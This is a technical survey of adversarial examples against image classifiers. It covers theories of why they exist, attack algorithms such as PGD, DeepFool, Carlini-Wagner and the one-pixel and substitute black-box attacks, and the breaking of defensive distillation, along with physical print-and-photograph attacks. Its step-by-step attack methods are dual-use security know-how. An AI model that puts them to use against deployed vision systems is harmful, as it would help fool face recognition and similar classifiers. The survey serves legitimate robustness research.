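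Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer between networks, and that networks trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images, just as the group's account of transferability implies. This seems right, and it suggests that fragile features explain much of why attacks transfer, while a network can also have many weaknesses that other networks don't share. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on this distinction with a metric that identifies "adversarial bugs", attacks that neither add nor remove fragile features. It uses them to explain why training on "robustified" images gives less protection than adversarial training.

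The fragile features are more useful for some tasks than for others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examined whether a network can learn good general representations from them, and found that they were much less useful for methods that learn without labels. A true image feature should help those methods too, so the fragile features may partly result from training networks to predict labels.

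### Whether people respond to the same perturbations

Ilyas and colleagues describe the fragile features as incomprehensible to humans. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises instead that many of them are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, perturbations might sway people slightly.

Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2018. They made perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, added them to photographs, and flashed each picture for less than a tenth of a second. People then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", and made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals or on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. The last comparison rules out the explanation that any added clutter makes a briefly shown image harder to read. However, the perturbations were large enough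 to notice on a screen.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Elsayed and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People picked the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

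The results of these experiments count against the idea that the perturbations are meaningless to human vision. But neither experiment shows that people are fooled by adversarial examples in the way networks are. Someone who leans towards one of two nearly identical flower pictures as the more catlike still sees flowers. The results are also weaker evidence about attacks tuned to a single network, which are less likely to use patterns from the data than perturbations that work on many networks.

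### High-dimensional geometry

Some theorists argue that any imperfect classifier must have adversarial examples if its inputs have enough dimensions. Their proofs use concentration of measure, which means that in simple high-dimensional shapes, a region that holds even a small share of the points lies close to almost all the others.

The standard case is a cloud of points whose n coordinates are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the cloud wrong. Whatever the shape of the error region, the share of points within a distance r of it is at least

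Φ(r − 2.33)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ(−2.33) = 1%. At r = 2.33, at least half the points lie within reach of an error, and at r = 4.65 at least 99% do. These distances do not depend on n, but the typical length of a point is √n. For 784 inputs, the number in an MNIST digit, that length is 28, and r = 2.33 is 8% of it. For the 150,528 inputs of a colour photograph, the length is about 388 and the same distance is only 0.6% of it.

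The argument would explain why so many defences fail, since it covers every classifier with that error rate. But it depends on how the inputs are distributed, and natural images do not fill a Gaussian cloud or the surface of a sphere. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* found that the images of each class are strongly localised, which violates the assumptions of these theorems and means that an error region can lie far from most real images.

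Even so, in the same paper's tests, raising the resolution of vegetable and seed pictures from 64 to 400 cut the mean squared change needed for an untargeted attack from 0.000667 to 0.0000432, a fifteenfold drop. On food photographs the drop was between fivefold and sixfold. Enlarging the old perturbation along with the picture would have left this average unchanged, so enlargement alone does not explain the drop. The result seems to conflict with Tanay and Griffin's finding that dimension makes no difference. The change needed for targeted attacks fell even more. On average, they needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted attacks on the smallest vegetable and seed pictures, but 2.25 times on the largest.

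*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* attributes adversarial examples to the set of all images that a network assigns to a concept, rather than to the shape of the data. This set has such a high dimension that it passes close to almost any image, so an attacker needs to change an image only slightly to move it into the set. On this view, a defence would have to lower the set's dimension.

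These geometric arguments explain why inputs have errors nearby better than they explain why different networks share those errors. The concentration theorems apply to each classifier separately, so two classifiers could satisfy them with error regions in entirely different places.

### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation is based on how a network stores features. A layer with 20 units has only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can represent 100 features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, because the interference between them stays small. An attacker can increase the interference by activating many features at once. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the attacker can raise every feature by 0.1. Raising the target directly adds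 0.1 to its reading, while interference from the others adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested a 2022 suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that superposition helps explain adversarial vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis used toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the features were sparser, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable. The correlation between the number of features packed in and vulnerability was about 0.99 for attacks tailored to the toy network. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit. Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which makes the cause of the added vulnerability harder to isolate, but the adversarially trained networks showed the same trend with the data held fixed.

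Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately than that of non-robust ones, which they take as a sign of less superposition. A multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. FGSM raised it only to 128, so attacks do not always require a large increase in active features at that stage.

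Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which the true label can be recalculated after every attack. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network has to pass k classes through a layer of m units. For a small L2 perturbation that favours class b over class a, the best direction is

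δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_b − w_a)

where W is the matrix that maps the input into the layer, and w_a and w_b are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. Attacks found by gradient search matched this formula closely, with cosine similarities from 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When the layer had as many units as there were classes, the network kept the classes perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

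Stevinson and colleagues tested how often adversarial examples transfer between networks trained from different random starts. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. A correlation pattern across all the classes made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. In these experiments one can inspect how shared data produce shared weaknesses, whereas Ilyas and colleagues infer this link from how well networks learn.

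The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final step of vision transformers, a newer type of image network. On CIFAR-10, the overlap between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well when the layer had 2 units (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had 10 (0.16). The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer's width changed. If overlap in this layer were the main cause of vulnerability, widening it should have increased resistance. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

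Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found more direct evidence against the simple version of the theory. They estimated how many features a network effectively uses from how evenly its activity spreads over the features of a sparse autoencoder. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower this number. On ten-class tasks it fell by up to 60%, but on two-class tasks it as much as doubled. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add defensive features, and that only networks short of capacity remove features. Their feature count and Gorton and Lewis's reconstruction error are both indirect measures, which may partly explain why the results disagree.

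Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect superposition to the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood in for fragile features. Adversarial training dropped only the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. Ordinary training kept every feature at the two highest levels, so the attacks caused the loss there. But the strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, and an attack scaled to the whole input could easily overwhelm the weak ones. The toy network also reconstructs its input instead of predicting labels, so "fragile" here only means faint. Ilyas and colleagues used the term for features that help predict the label but are easily disrupted by an attack.

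## Attack methods from 2015 to 2017

By the end of 2014, an attacker could either search slowly for a very small perturbation or take a single fast step that produced a larger one. Over the next three years, researchers developed attacks that were more accurate, changed fewer pixels, or worked without access to the target's weights. The new attacks also defeated defensive distillation, which had seemed to stop almost every earlier attack.

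### How the norm shapes an attack

Suppose a classifier with two inputs answers "positive" when f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is above zero and "negative" when it is below. At x = (2, 1), the score f is 5. To change the answer, an attacker must lower the score by 5, and the smallest change to x that does this depends on the norm used to measure it.

- **L2:** The shortest path runs straight to the boundary, along the weights (3, 4). The step is −5/25 × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1.
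- **L∞:** Only the largest change counts, so the attacker moves both inputs equally. Lowering each by 1 would reduce the score by 3 + 4 = 7, so each must move by 5/7, or about 0.71.
- **L0:** The attacker changes one input and leaves the other alone. The best choice is x₂, which has the larger weight and must move by 5/4 = 1.25.

| Step | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 2 | **1** | 0.8 |
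| (−0.71, −0.71) | 2 | 1.01 | **0.71** |
| (0, −1.25) | **1** | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Each step ends exactly on the boundary, so the attacker has to go slightly further to change the answer.

The differences grow with the number of inputs. If a linear classifier gives 784 pixels equal weight, an attack that changes only one pixel must change it 784 times as much as an attack that changes every pixel. L∞ attacks therefore spread a faint change over the whole image, while L0 attacks make a few pixels much brighter or darker. A pixel can't go beyond black or white, so a one-pixel attack may not exist.

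In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, but it changes with the image. The methods below deal with this in different ways.

### Taking many small steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once, at the original image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a paper mainly about printed photographs, took many smaller steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Their basic iterative method starts from the original image x₀ and repeats

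x_{N+1} = Clip(x_N + α·sign(∇ₓJ(x_N, y)))

where J is the loss for the correct label y and α is the step size. "Clip" brings back any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original, and keeps all values between 0 and 255. The permitted images form a box around the original, and the attack climbs the loss inside that box.

Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one brightness level per step and took 20 steps for ε = 16. A pixel whose slope stays positive rises by 16 levels and then stays at the edge of the box. A pixel whose slope turns negative after five steps rises by 5 levels, then falls for the remaining 15 steps and ends 10 levels below its original value. FGSM would have raised both pixels by 16 levels.

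On ImageNet, the iterative method fooled the Inception v3 network more often than FGSM did for ε below 48, but it did not improve at larger values. At ε = 128, FGSM reduced accuracy almost to zero, but it also made the pictures unrecognisable to people.

The iterative attack's advantage over FGSM is much greater when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner ran targeted versions of both attacks on Inception v3 with randomly chosen labels. FGSM succeeded on 2% of the images, even though they searched for the best ε for each one, while the iterative attack succeeded on 99% with an average L∞ change of 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels.

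Kurakin and colleagues also introduced a targeted variant that lowers the loss for the label with the lowest predicted probability, which can cause the network to label a dog as an airplane rather than as another breed of dog. None of these methods guarantees that the network will misclassify the image.

### Random starts and multi-step adversarial training

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues based a training method on a version of this attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the box instead of at the original image, takes the same signed steps, and projects the result back into the box whenever a step leaves it. An attacker can run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

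They described attack and defence as a single problem:

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here θ is the network's weights, S is the set of permitted perturbations, L is the loss, and E is the average over images x with labels y. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, and in the outer minimisation, the defender looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, the defender runs PGD on each batch of training images and updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels.

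If the defender could solve the inner problem exactly, a low enough loss on an image would guarantee that no permitted perturbation could fool the network on it. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so Mądry and colleagues tested how much its results depend on the starting point by running it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but with nearly equal losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss, though they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher losses could exist.

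They trained an MNIST network against attacks with 40 steps of size 0.01 and ε = 0.3, and a CIFAR-10 network against attacks with 7 steps of 2 brightness levels and ε = 8. The table gives the accuracy of the trained networks under white-box attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the training settings | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |
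| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |

The strongest PGD attack took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the extra steps and starting points lowered the network's accuracy by almost 4 percentage points, so testing with a weaker attack would have overstated its robustness.

PGD training with seven attack steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each weight update requires seven extra gradient computations. It also reduced accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 architecture reached 87.3% with PGD training, compared with 95.2% with ordinary training. Small MNIST networks that could learn from clean digits failed to learn under PGD training and gave every image the same label.

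The protection also depends on the limit used in training. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just beyond its training limit of ε = 0.3. No network could withstand attacks with an L∞ limit above 0.5, because the attacker could then turn every image uniform grey. An adversarial patch falls outside these limits because its pixels can take any value.

### DeepFool

With a fixed ε, an attack finds out whether the network fails within that distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, instead looked for the smallest change that alters the label, as Szegedy and colleagues had done in 2013. For a classifier with two classes and a curved boundary, DeepFool replaces the score f with its linear approximation at the current point, takes the shortest step to where that approximation reaches zero, and repeats:

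rᵢ = −f(xᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ)/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

In the worked case above, this gives (−0.6, −0.8) and reaches the boundary in one step. A curved score can take more steps. For example, the single-input score f(x) = x² − 2 has a value of 2 and a slope of 4 at x = 2, so the first step leads to x = 1.5. The score there is 0.25 and the slope is 3, so the second step leads to about 1.417, close to the true boundary at √2, or about 1.414.

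This is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. It can approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool enlarges the total perturbation by 2%. In the example, that moves the point to 1.405, across the boundary.

With several classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to every other label by dividing the current label's lead in score by the L2 size of the difference between the two labels' gradients. A lower-scoring label can be nearer than the runner-up. For example, a label that trails by 6 with a gradient difference of 10 is 0.6 away, while one that trails by 2 with a gradient difference of 2 is 1 away. DeepFool steps towards the nearest label, then recalculates all the distances.

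The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbation divided by the L2 size of the image.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | 2013 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Network in Network on CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| GoogLeNet on ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | Not tested |

DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 network, while the 2013 search took more than 50 seconds. The comparison with FGSM puts FGSM at a disadvantage, because FGSM is designed for L∞ and had to use a single ε large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. But DeepFool's L∞ version also made smaller changes, about a third to half the size of FGSM's.

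Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained existing networks for five more passes on perturbed images only. Training on DeepFool examples increased the size of the perturbation needed to fool the MNIST networks by about 50%, while training on FGSM examples sometimes reduced it. LeNet's error on clean digits fell from 1% to 0.8% with DeepFool examples but rose to 4.4% with FGSM examples. They suggest that the FGSM changes were large enough to make some digits actually look like other digits. Training on DeepFool perturbations two or three times as large also reduced robustness. However, they measured robustness with DeepFool, so the gains may not apply to other attacks.

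DeepFool cannot target a chosen label, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes. It also doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation, because each step moves toward the boundary that appears nearest at that point. Carlini and Wagner later found perturbations about two-thirds the size of DeepFool's on MNIST, a third on ImageNet and a fifth on CIFAR-10.

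### Changing only a few pixels

Papernot and colleagues designed their 2015 attack for the L0 norm. It is targeted, and it changes a few pixels as strongly as possible. The attacker computes the Jacobian, a table of slopes showing how each of the network's outputs changes with each input. A pixel is useful if brightening it raises the output for the target label t and lowers the total for all other labels. The saliency map gives each useful pixel i the score

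S(i) = (∂F_t/∂xᵢ) × |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂xᵢ|

and gives every other pixel zero.

Few single pixels both raise the target's output and lower the others when brightened, so the attacker looks for pairs that do. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the target's output at a rate of 5 but also raises the others at a rate of 0.1, while brightening a second pixel lowers the target's output at a rate of 0.5 and the others at a rate of 6. Together they raise the target's output at a rate of 4.5 and lower the others at a rate of 5.9. The attacker turns the best pair fully white, recomputes the Jacobian, and repeats until the network gives the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

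Papernot and colleagues tried to make a network misclassify 30,000 MNIST digits as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. They allowed changes to at most 14.5% of the pixels, and 97.10% of the attempts succeeded. The successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. When the researchers darkened pixels instead of brightening them, only 64.7% of the attempts succeeded.

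The white specks are easy to see, so the researchers tested whether people could still read the digits. Participants correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed. Beyond that, accuracy dropped to 71%. Most of the altered digits therefore meet the requirement that a person would still judge them correctly.

The search over pairs is slow on large images. An input to Inception v3 contains 268,203 numbers, so the attack has to compare about 36 billion pairs at every step. Carlini and Wagner therefore could not run the attack on ImageNet, and its success rate fell sharply when they removed the search over pairs.

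*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) reduced the number of changed pixels to one. The attack needs only the network's output scores. It uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions without gradients. Each of the 400 candidates consists of five numbers that give a pixel's position and its new red, green and blue values. In each of up to 100 rounds, the attack combines randomly chosen candidates to make 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaces its parent if it works better.

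The researchers measured the paper's main success rates, between 63.53% and 72.85% on three CIFAR-10 networks, on a version of the test images published by the competition site Kaggle, which includes blurred, rotated and otherwise altered copies. They also counted images that the networks already got wrong. Success rates were much lower on correctly classified images from the original test set.

| Network | Kaggle images | Random pixel changes on Kaggle images | Original test images |
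|---|---|---|---|
| All convolution network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The random baseline also shows that many of the Kaggle images were easy to move across the decision boundary. On ImageNet, where one pixel is a far smaller part of the picture, the attack worked on 16.04% of 150 photographs given to AlexNet.

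Su and colleagues suggest that their results weaken the linear explanation, because changing one pixel was enough, without small changes building up across many pixels. But the attack changed that pixel's colour values by a large amount, an average of 123 to 145 levels out of 255, depending on the CIFAR-10 network. The linear explanation concerns changes too small to matter individually, so it is compatible with these results. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) also treats vulnerability to one-pixel attacks and vulnerability to ordinary attacks as separate weaknesses, because a network with either one may not have the other.

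### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner returned in 2016 to the slow search of 2013 and tested its parts separately. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

where δ is the perturbation and f is a function that is zero or less only when the network gives the target label. They compared seven choices for f, and the average perturbation from the worst was about three times as large as from the best. The cross-entropy loss used in 2013 was not among the best.

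Their preferred function uses logits, the network's raw scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)_t, −κ)

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i, and t is the target label. If the highest other logit is 8 and the target's is 5, f is 3. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the target's logit equals the highest other logit, and it falls no further. Making the network more confident then no longer reduces f, so the optimiser can work on shrinking the perturbation. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 above the highest other logit.

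Another advantage of logits is that the target's logit changes almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, while its probability stays close to zero at first and then rises steeply. A constant c large enough to start a probability-based search is therefore far too large later, when the search should keep the perturbation small. For one of the rejected functions, the average constant was around a million.

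To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack replaces the altered image with a new variable w:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so any w gives a valid image. The optimiser can therefore try any w without clipping values to the valid range.

The constant c here multiplies the attack's goal, whereas in 2013 it multiplied the size of the change, so the attacker looks for the smallest c that works. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search to find it when they compared the functions. In 70% of cases, this c gave a distance within 5% of the smallest found for any c. Finally, the attacker rounds the pixels to whole brightness levels so that the result can be saved as an ordinary image file. If rounding undoes the attack, the attacker repairs it one pixel at a time.

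Carlini and Wagner also built L0 and L∞ versions. The L0 attack can change every pixel at first. It runs the L2 attack, then freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats this until the L2 attack fails with the remaining pixels. The L∞ version penalises every change above a threshold and gradually lowers the threshold, because penalising only the largest change made the search swing back and forth between pixels.

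The table compares average perturbations with those of the best earlier attack for each norm. The L0 and L∞ figures are for random target labels, and the L2 figures are for the easiest target because DeepFool is untargeted.

| Norm and earlier attack | MNIST, earlier | MNIST, new | CIFAR-10, earlier | CIFAR-10, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, saliency map | 45 | 16 | 58 | 13 |
| L2, DeepFool | 2.11 | 1.36 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
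| L∞, iterative steps | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

The new attacks succeeded on every image tested, including those from ImageNet. They improved greatly on earlier attacks for L0 and L2 but only slightly for L∞, where repeated signed steps already did nearly as well. Carlini and Wagner write that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one brightness level. Their average L∞ change was 0.004 (one level) for untargeted attacks, but 0.006 for random target labels and 0.01 for the least likely label.

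The attack's main disadvantage is that it was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image. The delay hardly matters when attacking a single image, but it makes the method a poor choice for adversarial training, which needs new examples at every step.

### How defensive distillation failed

Carlini and Wagner developed their attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence that had seemed very successful. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) adapted it from distillation, a method for training a small network to copy a large one. Defensive distillation keeps the two networks the same size and aims for a smoother model.

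The method changes the softmax by dividing every logit by a temperature T. If two labels have logits 5 apart, the higher one gets a probability of 99.3% at T = 1, but only 51.2% at T = 100. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for each training image. These "soft labels" can show that a particular 7 looks somewhat like a 1. The defender then trains a second network on the soft labels at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 when the network is used.

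Defensive distillation used soft labels to discourage overconfidence and a high temperature to flatten the gradients that attackers follow. On MNIST, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 reduced the success rate of the saliency map attack from 91% to 0.5%.

Carlini and Wagner showed that distillation made the networks' gradients too small for some attacks to use. Training at a temperature of T = 100 divides a network's logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. To give one of two labels a probability of 99.3% during training, the network must make that label's logit 500 higher than the other's, instead of 5. When T returns to 1, this gap gives the other label a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit numbers round to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so an attack that depends on it can't start. In Carlini and Wagner's test, distillation at T = 100 raised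 the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482.

Vanishing gradients had already hindered Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors. Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids this problem because it works directly on the logits. Their attacks succeeded on every image given to the distilled networks. For random target labels, the average L2 change was 2.2 on MNIST, up from 1.76 without distillation, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, up from 0.33. The CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, but a change of 0.60 is still under 3 brightness levels per color value when spread evenly over the image. On MNIST, the distance needed to fool the network had almost no correlation (−0.05) with distillation temperature over the range from 1 to 100.

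They also defeated distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made high-confidence adversarial examples for an ordinary MNIST network by raising κ, then tested them on the distilled one. Nearly all of them transferred at κ = 40, while κ = 20 was enough for an undefended second network. Dividing the logits by T made the 2013 search work again, but FGSM still failed against the distilled network for reasons that remained unexplained.

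### Attacking through a substitute

All the gradient attacks above require the network's weights. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked models that returned only a label. Their attacker starts with a handful of images and creates the rest, whereas the earlier surrogate attack of Biggio and colleagues required a collection of similar files and knowledge of the type of classifier.

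1. The attacker collects a small set of images, such as ten of each digit, and asks the target model to label them.
2. The attacker trains a substitute network on the images and labels.
3. For each image x, the attacker makes a new one, x + λ·sign(∇ₓF_y(x)), where F_y is the substitute's output for the label y that the target gave x. The step size λ is usually 0.1.
4. The target labels the new images, and the attacker retrains the substitute on the enlarged set. Steps 3 and 4 repeat several times.
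5. The attacker runs FGSM or another white-box attack on the substitute and sends the resulting images to the target.

Step 3 chooses images in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, since those images reveal the most about the target's boundaries. Substitutes trained on random noise learned nothing useful. The number of images doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

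The first target was an MNIST classifier from MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. The researchers uploaded 50,000 digits, and the service trained a model with 94.97% accuracy without revealing its design. One substitute started from 150 MNIST test images and reached 81.20% accuracy. FGSM examples made for it at ε = 0.3 fooled MetaMind's model 84.24% of the time. A second substitute started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. It reached only 67.00% accuracy, but its examples still fooled the model 78.72% of the time.

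Papernot and colleagues repeated the test with models trained on Amazon's and Google's services. The table shows how often each model misclassified FGSM examples at ε = 0.3.

| Queries to the target | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | **96.19%** | 84.50% | **88.94%** |
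| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The refinements periodically reversed the direction of the added steps and, in later rounds, extended only a random selection of images. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was itself a form of logistic regression, which helps explain why such a simple substitute worked so well.

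These attacks targeted MNIST models that the researchers had created in their own accounts using the companies' training services, though they are sometimes described as attacks on commercial classifiers. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes these models from Google Cloud Vision, which Google trained on large amounts of its own data. The misclassification rates also include digits that the models would have misread anyway, about 8% for Amazon and Google. In addition, a perturbation with an ε of 0.3 is easy to see on MNIST. The experiments still show that an attacker does not need the model's weights, its training data or even its output probabilities.

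The substitute attack also gets past defences that only hide gradients, an approach Papernot and colleagues call gradient masking. FGSM failed when they aimed it directly at a distilled MNIST network, but worked through a substitute at every distillation temperature they tried. Against an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.15, a direct attack at ε = 0.4 succeeded 43.29% of the time, compared with 71.25% for one through a substitute.

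Adversarial training at ε = 0.3 cut the substitute attack's success rate to 1.31% at the same ε. However, the training used examples made with one-step FGSM, and multi-step attacks later broke networks trained this way.

### Current tests and scores

PGD is still widely used for adversarial training and as a first test of a defence. AutoAttack, the standard combined test for L∞ robustness, includes versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of them uses a loss based on differences between logits, like Carlini and Wagner's. AutoAttack also includes the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat, as DeepFool does. Its last component, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the model's scores, so it can expose a defence that hides its gradients. AutoAttack does not test the L0 norm, so it has no counterpart to the saliency map and one-pixel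 attacks.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly under attack. Its main CIFAR-10 ranking allows untargeted L∞ changes of up to 8/255, the same limit Mądry and colleagues used in 2017. It scores models with AutoAttack and also takes account of adaptive attacks, which researchers tailor to a particular defence. Its entry rules exclude some types of defence that tend to block gradient-based attacks without making the model more robust.

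The best result is now well above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported. In May 2026, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, an unofficial tracker, listed a top score of 71.1% on this benchmark. It included only three models, and the leader dated from 2023, so the current record is probably higher. A model that scores 71.1% is still wrong on almost three in ten small photographs when each value can change by up to 8 brightness levels.

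## Adversarial examples that survive printing and photography

In a digital attack, the attacker gives the network exact pixel values. To fool a network that sees through a camera, the attacker has to alter a physical object, and every step between the object and the network changes the pixel values. A printer can reproduce only some colours, and gets many of those slightly wrong. Lighting shifts them again, the camera adds noise, and software crops and resizes the photograph, so one pixel of the original file may be spread over several pixels.

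These errors can be much larger than the perturbation. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, fooled a face-recognition network by changing a face's pixels by an average of 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. When they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error was 22.9 levels per pixel. The attack might still work, because printing errors, like random noise, may largely cancel out, but only printing and photographing the images can confirm this.

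### Photographs of printed images

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed adversarial images made to fool Inception v3, whose weights they knew. They used three attacks: FGSM, the basic iterative method that repeats FGSM in small steps, and an iterative variant that aims for the least likely label. They printed the original and altered images on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, then photographed the pages by hand with a Nexus 5X phone. They took the photographs in normal indoor light with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page, but did not carefully control the lighting, angle or distance. Software used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and crop out the pictures. They tested 102 images for each combination of attack and perturbation size ε.

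To measure the damage, they defined the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that stop working after a transformation such as printing and photography:

d = (images right before the attack, wrong after it, and right again in the photograph) / (images right before the attack and wrong after it)

Suppose a network correctly labels 80 of 100 original images, and an attack makes it mislabel 50 of those 80. After those 50 altered images are printed and photographed, the network labels 20 of them correctly. The destruction rate is 20/50, or 40%. This rate excludes the 20 images the network mislabeled from the start and the 30 on which the attack failed.

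The table gives destruction rates for randomly chosen images and for images the attacker selected. The attacker selected only images for which the network labeled the original correctly and the digital adversarial version wrongly, both with at least 80% confidence. The limit ε is in brightness levels.

| Attack | Images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
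| FGSM | Selected | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | Random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative | Selected | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least likely label | Random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Least likely label | Selected | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

At ε = 16, the least-likely-label attack was the strongest when the network received the image files directly, but the weakest when it received photographs of the printed images. On randomly chosen images, the attack cut the network's accuracy to 1.0% on the files, while accuracy on the photographs was 60.0%. Accuracy on FGSM images was almost the same either way, at 36.3% for the files and 36.4% for the photographs. The network correctly labelled 79.8% of the photographs of the unaltered images used in the FGSM test, so printing and photography alone caused only a minority of the errors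 on the FGSM photographs.

The destruction rate makes the attacks look slightly better than they were, because it counts a photograph as a surviving attack even if the network would also have misclassified a photograph of the original image. Among the selected images for FGSM at ε = 16, the network misclassified 18.2% of the photographs of unaltered images. The samples are also small. The 12.5% figure, for example, is based on roughly 50 images, so each image changes it by about two percentage points.

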